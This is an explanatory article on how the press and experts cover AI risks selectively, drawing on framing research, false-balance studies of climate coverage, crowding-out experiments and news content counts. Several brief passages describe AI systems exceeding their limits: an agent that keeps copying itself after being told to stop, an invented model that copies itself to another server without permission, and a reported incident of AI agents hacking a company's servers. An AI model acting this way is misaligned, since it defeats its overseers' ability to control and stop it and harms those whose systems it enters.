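# Selective coverage of AI risks in the press and in expert statements

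## What it means to say that AI risks are covered selectively

People who write or speak about artificial intelligence (AI) choose what to mention. A news report on a new chatbot may give its price and test scores but leave out how criminals could use it. A scientist's warning about human extinction may leave out the people who have already lost money to AI-assisted fraud. Critics who see a pattern in such choices call it selective coverage, usually as a criticism. Media researchers have studied the same kind of pattern in political news for more than half a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

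Selection is not a fault in itself. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw's 1972 study of news coverage during an American election, reports that a newspaper uses only about 15 percent of the material available to it on a given day. Nearly every article leaves out far more than it includes, so the absence of a risk from a report tells a reader very little by itself. A charge of selective coverage can be checked only if it states who left out what, from which body of text, by which standard, and for what reason. An omission, in this sense, is the absence of something that a stated standard requires.

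The claim that "the press ignores the dangers of AI" identifies the body of text only vaguely and leaves out the other three parts. Two researchers could each count carefully and still disagree about "the press" because they used different collections of articles. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, but left out the New York Times and the Washington Post because both require a subscription. Six of the most comprehensive earlier studies drew mainly on the New York Times.

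*What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) points out that a convincing test for bias needs a benchmark of unbiased reporting, and that simple benchmarks fail. For example, a Los Angeles weather report should not give snow as much attention as sunshine. In the paper's own benchmark, people who don't hear a piece of news act on what they already believed, and an editor who serves the audience's interests reports the news when the loss from acting on the old belief exceeds the cost of the airtime. News therefore has a stronger claim to coverage the further it departs from what people expected. The paper applies this benchmark to American network television from 1968 to 2013. The networks appeared to favour bad unemployment news over good, and American military casualties in Iraq over those in Afghanistan, but this apparent bias shrank greatly or disappeared after accounting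 for newsworthiness. The method does not transfer directly to AI risk, which has no counterpart to the monthly unemployment rate, but uneven coverage of AI risk may also have an explanation other than bias.

### Framing and agenda setting

Coverage can be selective in what it emphasizes as well as in which subjects it leaves out. In *Framing* (1993), the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the definition that many later researchers use: to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Salience means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable information is to an audience. A frame typically defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgment and recommends a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Drawing attention to some aspects of a subject also draws it away from others.

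Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it.

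A reporter can present a powerful new AI model as a move in a race between companies. The problem is then who is ahead, and the natural remedy is to build faster. One sentence about danger near the end does not change that frame because, as Entman notes, a few scattered opposing facts are not enough to challenge the dominant frame. An article can therefore mention a risk and still leave most readers unaware of it. Entman adds that communicators make framing judgments consciously or unconsciously, so intent cannot be inferred from a frame alone.

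Agenda setting is the influence of the press on which subjects people consider important. It differs from persuasion because a newspaper may convince its readers that a question matters without changing anyone's opinion on it. McCombs and Shaw looked for this influence in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the emphasis in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts. The correlation between the voters' ranking of issues and the emphasis in prominent news items was 0.967, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

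"The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media" acknowledges that this figure does not prove that the press set the agenda. The study compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and the coverage partly reflected what the candidates chose to talk about. The paper argues that influence from the media to voters is more plausible than the reverse, because none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill. If coverage of AI has the same effect, readers may come to see a risk as unimportant because reporters seldom mention it.

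### Where selection happens

D'Alessio and Allen (2000), in *Media bias in presidential elections*, distinguished three kinds of bias. Gatekeeping bias concerns which stories run. For example, an editor might cover the launch of an AI model but not a safety evaluation published the same morning. Coverage bias concerns how much space each side gets. A reporter might give an AI company's chief executive ten paragraphs and a critic one. Statement bias concerns how favourable the wording is. A headline writer might choose between "experts warn" and "doomsayers claim".

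Media suspected of bias may turn out to show little of it. When D'Alessio and Allen combined 59 quantitative studies of American presidential campaigns since 1948, they found no significant partisan bias in newspapers as a whole, almost none in news magazines, and only small and probably insubstantial biases in television network news. Bias is also easier to judge in campaign coverage than in AI coverage, because an even split between the two main parties offers at least a rough starting point. There is no similar starting point for deciding what share of AI coverage should go to fraud, job losses or human extinction.

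Gatekeeping is the hardest of these to study from outside, because readers never see the stories that an editor turned down. Pashler and Heriot observe in *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias* that reporters guard against bias by seeking comment from both sides of a dispute, but this offers no real protection when bias has already affected the choice of story.

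### Which risks, and why someone might leave them out

"AI risk" covers several kinds of risk, and a report may deal with one while ignoring the rest. Safety risks are dangers from advanced AI systems that act outside human control or that people use to cause mass harm. One example is an AI agent that keeps copying itself to new computers after its operators have ordered it to stop. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has imagined an AI that is told to make diamonds and kills everyone on Earth to use the atoms in their bodies. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay critical of such warnings, recounts the scenario and dismisses it as full of holes. Present harms are those that AI already causes, such as discrimination, privacy loss, job loss and fraud, as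 when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money.

Existential risk is the extreme end of safety risk, and the difference affects any count of coverage. A report on an AI system that could help someone make a pathogen covers a safety risk even if it never uses the word "extinction". General pessimism is also a poor guide to safety coverage, because an article about AI disappointing its investors is pessimistic but doesn't warn of danger. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) included "lack of progress" among the concerns they looked for in the news, alongside loss of control and job displacement.

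A newspaper might print 600 words on a new AI model without mentioning loss of control. Ordinary limits may explain the omission if the reporter had two hours, little space and an assignment about the model's price. The omission may reflect disagreement if the reporter knows the arguments but judges the risk too small or too speculative to include, or ignorance if the reporter has never encountered the arguments or hasn't understood them. It may reflect bias, a consistent slant in what the reporter selects, which the reporter need not intend or notice. It may also be strategic messaging, if the reporter knowingly leaves the risk out to influence readers.

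The 600-word article looks the same in all five cases, so readers need evidence from outside it to tell the reasons apart. Critics tend to give too little attention to the ordinary limits on newsrooms. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, describes newsrooms that cannot keep up with constant releases, rarely check later whether a product worked, and lack the money for deeper reporting. *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets* describes political bias as recurring, whether or not anyone intends it, so a single missing sentence is not enough to establish bias.

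Experts and campaigners also choose which risks to emphasize. Freethink accuses people who warn of extinction of strategic messaging, saying they have switched to talking about "national security" because it is more palatable. They may also have changed their wording because they found a second argument that they believe.

### A short history of AI coverage

For most of its history, AI was a minor subject in the news. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and paid online workers to label over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Coverage fell with the "AI winter" of 1987, a collapse of interest in the field, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control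 of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, but that level was close to zero. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 such mentions in thirty years, even though they accepted a label when only one of three workers had chosen it.

Several other studies reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues found that a large increase in AI coverage began between 2014 and 2016. In one of them, about 40 percent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 were in articles from the final year. Coverage seems to have first peaked around then. Nguyen and Hekman, whose work is also in the review, report that coverage in leading British and American outlets declined after 2018. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) shows a similar dip among ten technology outlets, whose output between 2016 and late 2022 was lowest in 2020. That dataset contains 824 articles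 from before 2016 and 12,851 from the next period, but it counts only articles that the outlets had filed on their own AI pages, and some outlets may have opened those pages late.

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Columbia Journalism Review showed that coverage on online news sites picked up about two months later, in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft added a related chatbot to its search engine. Over the six months after the release, Ryazanov and colleagues found a tenfold rise in media attention in the 18 outlets they studied. Experts and political leaders became more central to the discussion, and writers linked AI more closely with danger. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that the release caused each of these changes.

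Public warnings about AI were common through much of 2023. The investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and TIME magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June. Freethink reports that Hogarth's essay was the most read story on the newspaper's website that day, and that a Guardian article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. Freethink also reports that people later came to speak of AI more as an opportunity than as a threat. News outlets again covered extinction risk widely in September 2026.

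### Two opposite charges

People who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously often complain that the press leaves those dangers out, treating each new model as a product and repeating its maker's claims. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, does not make this complaint himself, but his article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives it some indirect support. It cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60 percent of AI articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. But most of the research he cites predates the growth in coverage after ChatGPT, and uncritical reporting of products could leave out discrimination just as easily as loss of control.

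The opposite charge is that talk of extinction leaves out harms already happening. Nielsen attributes it to the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes of an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasize possible extinction and in effect divert attention from discrimination, inequality and the technology's environmental harm. Diversion is a stronger claim than omission, because it requires that one subject displace the other. The journalist Karen Hao doubts that the two are so separate. She told Freethink that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones, which will intensify if no one deals with them. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Straight Arrow that reporters concentrate on big model releases and underestimate the effects that AI already has. If he is right, product news may crowd out coverage of present harms more than talk of extinction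 does.

Studies of tone do not settle whether AI risks are covered selectively. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found largely positive evaluations of AI, while Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent concerned helpful or other positive uses. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research on three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, and describes their reporting as more critical than earlier accounts had assumed. These results come from different outlets and years, and an article's tone does not establish whether it mentions a grave risk.

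The press could be neglecting both extinction and harms such as discrimination or fraud, if most AI coverage is about products and money. The two charges also rest on different standards. Critics who say the press neglects extinction usually cite what experts fear, while those who say it neglects discrimination or fraud cite recorded cases.

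## Deciding what the coverage should have contained

Shakeel Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, accuses most journalists of scoffing at the idea that machines may soon match human abilities. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, seem to reach the opposite verdict. They compared 12,924 English-language news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published since 2022, and report a "cautionary bias" in the North American ones.

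Both could be right, because they use different standards. Hashim compares press coverage with what AI researchers expect, while Piper and Pearman compare one region's coverage with that of other regions. An American article that warns about cheating in schools could count as cautionary in their study without mentioning the dangers Hashim has in mind. A critic who says something is missing therefore has to choose and defend a standard.

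### Five standards and how each goes wrong

People who think the press neglects extinction usually appeal to expert opinion. Hashim cites staff at AI companies and independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) reports the views of a different group, some of whom thought that stories about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) already distracted the public from pressing problems. One participant from the arts and humanities remarked that being easy to talk about doesn't make such scenarios the greatest risk. Whether a newspaper that never mentions superintelligence has left out something important or shown good judgment therefore depends on which experts are asked.

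Editors could agree on what the experts think and still disagree about how much coverage those views deserve. If the typical researcher puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 percent, one editor may consider that unlikely and drop the subject, while another may consider it intolerable and put it on the front page.

Public concern is a natural standard for newspaper coverage because newspapers exist to serve readers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews American polls and finds that concern about AI consistently outweighs excitement, although many people report both equally. The level of concern depends on the poll question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent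 about its effect on relationships. When asked to rank society's problems, respondents in the same survey put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Public concern also follows the news. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, matching press coverage of three deaths. A critic who judges newspapers by what worries the public is therefore partly judging them by their own earlier coverage. This favours the press, because a risk that reporters never mention will worry few readers, and leaving it out will seem reasonable.

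Incident databases are a less objective standard than they appear. The AI Incident Database, which groups reports of harm into numbered incidents, and a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development both rely largely on news reports, so using them to test the news is circular. If a fraudster clones a woman's voice to rob her father, and he tells only the police, the case appears in neither the newspaper nor the database, and the newspaper's coverage looks complete. Police records, court filings and complaints to regulators would give a more independent test. The databases are still useful for narrower questions, such as whether national newspapers took up incidents that local or specialist outlets had reported first. They can't show how much coverage the risk of extinction should have received, because they record only events that have happened.

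A critic who uses an official assessment doesn't have to pick experts one by one. The best known is the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with Bengio as chair. It covers misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society. Such assessments date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, months before AI agents from OpenAI hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, an incident described in The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. The report's scope is general-purpose AI, so a critic who relied on it alone could also overlook a narrow program that gives judges faulty predictions about defendants.

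Armona and colleagues define newsworthiness by how far an event departs from what the audience already believed. Of the five standards, only this one accounts for limited space, but it leaves out serious dangers that do not change, which may not count as news on any given day.

Working editors often apply a looser version of this test and treat whatever is new as newsworthy. Marisa Porto told Straight Arrow that pressure from technology companies forces journalists to report very quickly, so audiences get "more of what's new and less of what's nuanced". If "newsworthy" means whatever editors decide to print, any coverage would pass the test.

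### One article, several verdicts

In an invented case, a company releases a new AI model with a long safety document. One page reports that the model copied itself to a second server without permission in 3 of 1,000 test runs. A newspaper's 500-word report gives the model's price and test scores, and quotes an economist on call-centre jobs and a charity worried about teenagers who confide in chatbots, but doesn't mention the copying.

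| Standard | Verdict on the article | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of researchers who study loss of control | Fails | It leaves out the test result they would consider most important |
| Opinion of researchers who study discrimination | Fails | It doesn't say whether the model treats groups of people differently |
| Public concern | Passes | Jobs and children's relationships are among the public's main worries |
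| Incident database | Passes | The copying happened in a test and harmed nobody |
| Official assessment | Fails | Loss of control is among the risks the assessment covers |
| Newsworthiness | Depends | The result is news if earlier models never did this, but much less so if they did it just as often |

A critic of the newspaper and its editor can each find a standard that supports their side. They can avoid this by choosing the standard before reading the articles and matching it to the charge. If the charge is that the press neglects loss of control, a critic can use an official assessment to show that the subject belongs in AI coverage, and newsworthiness to judge whether it belonged in a particular article on a particular day. In the invented case, a fair critic would look up the results for the company's previous model before complaining.

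### False balance

An article can mention every view and still mislead readers about how much support each one has. This is called false balance when it gives two sides roughly equal weight even though the evidence strongly favours one. The classic study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers: the Los Angeles Times, the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

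Maxwell and Jules Boykoff searched for the phrase "global warming" in the four newspapers from 1988 to 2002. After removing opinion pieces, letters and book reviews, they had 3,543 news articles. They took every sixth one from a random starting point, for a sample of 636. They took their standard mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They then coded how each article treated the questions of whether humans were contributing to the warming and what anyone should do about it.

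Of the 636 articles in the sample, 340 dealt with the cause of the warming and so were relevant to the first question. Of these 340, 52.65 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35.29 percent presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, an approach the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. A further 6.18 percent emphasized doubt, and 5.88 percent presented only the human contribution.

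The Boykoffs argued that balance had become a substitute for checking, though they did not accuse reporters of political bias. A reporter on deadline rarely has the time or expertise to test a scientific claim but can always call someone who disagrees. Anyone able to supply the disagreement can exploit this. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate action proposed recruiting and training sympathetic scientists, and budgeted $600,000 for media. They intended to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

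On the second question, the study found that 78.20 percent of 367 relevant articles were balanced, giving roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent courses of action. The journalist John Fleck objected on his blog, Inkstain, that the IPCC describes what is happening and what to expect, and leaves governments to decide what to do and when. On this view, a reporter who quotes people for and against immediate cuts in emissions is describing a real political debate. In a later post, *boykoff revisited* (2008), Fleck accepted that the study found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but repeated that it confuses the science with the question of what ought to be done. His objection undermines the 78.20 percent finding but not the 52.65 percent finding.

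The study's findings are also specific to their period. Maxwell Boykoff's follow-up, *Flogging a dead norm?*, found that American newspapers still diverged from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but that the divergence declined over the next two years. It found no major divergence in British newspapers.

In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 2,397, or 90 percent, represented the science accurately, 150 were falsely balanced, and 113 denied or played down the human role. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, which the Boykoffs had excluded, so the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. They complain that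 other writers still cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem.

### Whether AI coverage is repeating the failures of climate coverage

Hashim wrote his essay for a series of predictions about journalism in 2025, according to *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously* in Transformer, his own newsletter. He also works for Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks.

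Hashim's argument starts in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. In his account, journalists then spent decades presenting two sides of a question that scientists had largely answered, and the public and politicians took the danger less seriously as a result. He fears that journalists will repeat the mistake with AGI. Many treat talk of it as a marketing stunt, but people inside AI companies are sincerely trying to build it and expect to succeed soon, and independent scientists such as Bengio and Hinton agree that it may be near. Hashim concedes that they could all be wrong, but argues that the effects on work, war and democracy would be so large that the possibility deserves serious reporting now, while the public can still influence the outcome.

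Shakeel Hashim asks newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI as marketing, to expand their coverage of AI, and to examine what a world with AGI could or should look like. He blames some of the gap in coverage on money, saying Tarbell often sees important stories go uncovered because newsrooms lack resources. He also discusses these limits in his interview with Daniel Filan (2025), *38.4 - Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*.

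The obvious objection to a comparison with climate coverage is that climate science had a consensus and AI risk does not. The Boykoffs could call balanced reporting biased only because they could compare it with the IPCC's findings. McAllister and colleagues could cite research showing that 97 percent of relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change. Experts have no comparable agreement on whether AI could cause human extinction or when AGI will arrive. In *The AI stories we tell*, Bloomberg climate reporter Akshat Rathi draws his own parallel between the two subjects, but he notes that climate science took decades to build its consensus and governing institutions, while AI is advancing much faster without either.

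This objection defeats Hashim's charge of false balance. Well-informed people disagree about extinction, so a reporter can reasonably quote Hinton on the risk and then quote a computer scientist who considers it far-fetched. The objection is much weaker against the charge of dismissal. If experts are divided, an article that presents AGI only as a sales pitch misrepresents their opinion, and so does one that presents catastrophe as the settled view. Coverage should report the disagreement, including who is on each side and why.

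"AI risk" also covers questions on which people agree to different degrees. Whether an AI agent broke into a company's servers is a question of fact, and a reporter who gives equal space to someone who denies a documented break-in creates false balance in the traditional sense. The claim that such agents will one day escape all human control is a forecast. Whether governments should slow AI development is a political choice, and Fleck's objection fully applies to it.

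Hashim's history has a flaw that matters for his warning. The Boykoffs found that newspapers did respond to Hansen at first. In 1988 and 1989, the vast majority of coverage emphasized the human contribution to global warming, and coverage did not differ significantly from the science. False balance took over in 1990, as the issue became political and a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople gained influence. This suggests that journalists failed more then than when the first warning came.

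AI may have reached that stage. The National Memo, a partisan outlet critical of the American right, collected remarks from September 2026 in which President Trump and several Fox hosts dismissed warnings about AI by likening them to warnings about climate change. The National Memo replies that the predictions of global warming came true. But the episode shows a limit of arguing by comparison, since someone who thinks the climate warnings were hysterical will draw the opposite lesson from the same comparison.

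A more general problem with relying on the single case of Hansen's warning is that it is famous because he was right. Other experts have issued warnings that came to nothing, and a press that gave all of them prominent coverage would often have misled its readers. To show that early warnings deserve prominence, Hashim would need to compare the harm from ignoring correct warnings with the harm from amplifying false ones. His argument assumes that the potential harm from AGI is so great that even a modest chance of it justifies the coverage. That assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the climate case.

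### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics who make the opposite charge also make an empirical claim, that attention to extinction takes attention away from harms such as discrimination and fraud. In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial as one example of wanting to push existential risk aside.

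The charge relies on attention being limited, since readers have only so much time, newspapers so many pages and legislatures so many sitting days. But these limits don't establish which subject gets less attention. An article on extinction might replace one on biased hiring software or one on football. It might even make readers more curious about AI's other dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

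Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group saw only headlines about existential risk, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

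As expected, the existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the crowding-out claim is right, the same headlines should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
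|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Only one effect in the table meets that threshold, an increase in concern about immediate harms.

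The best support for crowding out comes from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms slightly lower, by 0.42 points. That fall narrowly misses the threshold. The third study was larger and found a small rise instead. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42, though a much smaller fall remains possible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems, which is a more cautious conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

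Participants rated the risks only once, after seeing a single set of headlines, so the experiments cannot show the effects of months of coverage. Participants also did not have to choose between the risks, since they could rate both highly, but someone who considers both grave may still write to a legislator about only one.

A survey experiment cannot show what happens inside a newsroom or a parliament. Readers might remain just as worried about discrimination even if their newspaper no longer had a reporter covering it. The evidence about lawmakers is limited and mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 came five months after a widely reported statement by scientists and executives on the risk of extinction, and it still dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. At the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, held days later, most of the sessions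 on risk were about the dangers of advanced systems. Nobody knows what the order or the summit would have covered without the extinction debate.

Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages make people want to act. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

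If messages about extinction move so few people, they seem unlikely to draw much public attention away from other causes. The evidence for this is limited, because the test forced people to choose between messages and did not measure whether reading one reduced concern about another. It also used only three messages per theme, so one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

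The authors have a stake in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a policy institute. They want the public to demand regulation, and they recommend starting with jobs and children partly because the resulting rules could also reduce catastrophic risks. A campaigner who followed this advice would knowingly play down extinction while still fearing it, which is strategic messaging in the sense used here. The survey may still be right, but other researchers should repeat it with messages they wrote themselves.

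Some critics still hold that displacement occurs. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) writes that the technology industry persuaded the press to spend weeks on doomsday stories with little connection to reality, even though the hasty adoption of AI has plenty of potentially deadly consequences. Hoes and Gilardi's findings do not refute his complaint, because it concerns what newspapers print. But supporting it requires evidence that the space would otherwise have gone to those consequences rather than to product launches or share prices.

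Google search data examined by Trippenbach and colleagues hint that attention can also spread from one danger to another. When the press reported a teenager's suicide in August 2025, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" also rose. But search data are volatile, and in this one episode a present harm drew interest towards extinction, whereas the dispute is about whether extinction draws attention away from present harms. A direct test would check whether the same newspapers published fewer articles on fraud or discrimination in weeks when they published more on extinction, after allowing for the total amount of AI news.

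## Counting how often the press mentions a risk

A test like that needs a weekly count of articles on each risk. The usual measure is prevalence, the share of articles in a defined set that mention a given risk. Researchers collect articles, filter out the irrelevant ones, code the rest (assign them to categories by fixed rules), check the coding, and calculate the share. Their choices at each step can change the result.

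Two studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos show how this works. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers English-language news from 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Both use news published from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023.

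### From a million web addresses to 16,312 articles

For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues searched for 41 keywords in GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, and got 1,218,058 web addresses from 21,383 outlets. To exclude company and technical blogs, they kept only sites on a published list of national news outlets, which left 235,636 addresses. They also wanted to compare outlets by political leaning, so they dropped any without a suitable rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates the politics and reliability of news outlets. That left 163,314 addresses.

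A program then tried to download the text of each article and succeeded with 42,853 of them, or 26 percent. Most of the others were behind paywalls or sign-up pages, or were no longer online.

The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, for the next two steps. They first had it pick out the articles that described at least one effect of an AI system, good or bad, which left 32,439 articles. They then had it list every negative effect in those articles, in one sentence each. This produced 47,731 statements from 16,312 articles, or nearly three per article. The published percentages are shares of these 16,312 articles.

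The keywords include "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so a headset review or a report on a missile sale could be among the 42,853 articles. The list omits "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", although most articles on those subjects probably use the words "artificial intelligence" somewhere.

Other researchers filter by topic instead. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman searched for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including false matches such as "Air India". They tested four ways of picking out the articles that were really about AI against 100 articles labelled by hand. The best method was to have GPT-4o name each article's three central topics and keep the article if AI was one of them. This left 8,924 articles. The study's total of 12,924 also includes 4,000 rejected articles, which they kept for comparison.

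### What the count found

To build their categories, two of the three researchers labelled a random sample of 1,060 statements. GPT-4o then sorted the full set. The researchers reported results for the six broad categories that the model recognized most reliably.

| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation, fraud |
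| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.29% | Child abuse material, hate speech, weapons instructions |
| Existential | 7.24% | Extinction, collapse of civilization, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.86% | Energy and water use, mining for hardware |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can mention several risks.

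Within the larger categories, economic risks appeared in about 25 percent of articles, privacy in 13.6 percent and discrimination in 13.0 percent. Discrimination alone appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. These figures count against the view that extinction dominated AI news in these years, though they don't test whether it displaced other coverage. Allaham and colleagues describe existential risk as a small but not insignificant part of the coverage.

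The complaint about neglected present harms has more support in the case of environmental harm, which Weiss-Blatt includes in her list. Nearly four articles mentioned existential risk for every one that mentioned environmental harm. A count alone can't show whether 7.24 percent is too much or too little attention to give extinction.

Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of European articles, a similar share of Middle Eastern ones, and 6.7 percent of North American ones. The share was lowest in Africa. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check places on the right mentioned existential risk more often than those on the left (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent) but mentioned environmental risk less often (0.7 percent versus 2.4 percent). Outlets rated least biased mentioned nearly every risk less often than those at either political extreme.

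Some of the finer comparisons use very few articles. The paper's most striking figure is that 23.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets in Oceania covered existential risk. In the same group, 61.5 percent covered societal risk. These percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13, so the group may have contained as few as 13 articles. The paper says that such outlets were only marginally present in its Oceania sample.

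### One number of articles, three percentages

GPT-4o found a harm in 16,312 articles in the 27-country study, and about 1,181 of those (7.24 percent) mentioned existential risk. The researchers also published the sizes of the larger sets of articles, so readers can recalculate the percentage using those totals.

| Denominator | Articles | Share mentioning existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting a negative effect of AI | 16,312 | 7.24% |
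| Articles reporting any effect of AI | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| All articles retrieved | 42,853 | 2.8% |

A reader could quote the top row to argue that the press is obsessed with doom, or the bottom row to argue that it ignores the danger. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The top row shows how often extinction comes up when newspapers discuss AI's harms. The bottom row is closer to what a regular reader of AI news would come across, although the headset reviews and stories about missile sales lower the figure.

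The two lower figures are also accurate only if none of the articles GPT-4o filtered out mentioned existential risk, and some may have. The filter was meant to keep articles describing effects of "an AI system", meaning a model or an application, and a column about what some future AI might do to humanity may not describe any such effect. The true share of all retrieved articles could therefore be somewhat above 2.8 percent.

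GPT-4o classed 1,647 of the 47,731 negative statements, or 3.5 percent, as existential. That is about half the 7.24 percent found by counting articles, because most articles that mentioned extinction also mentioned other harms.

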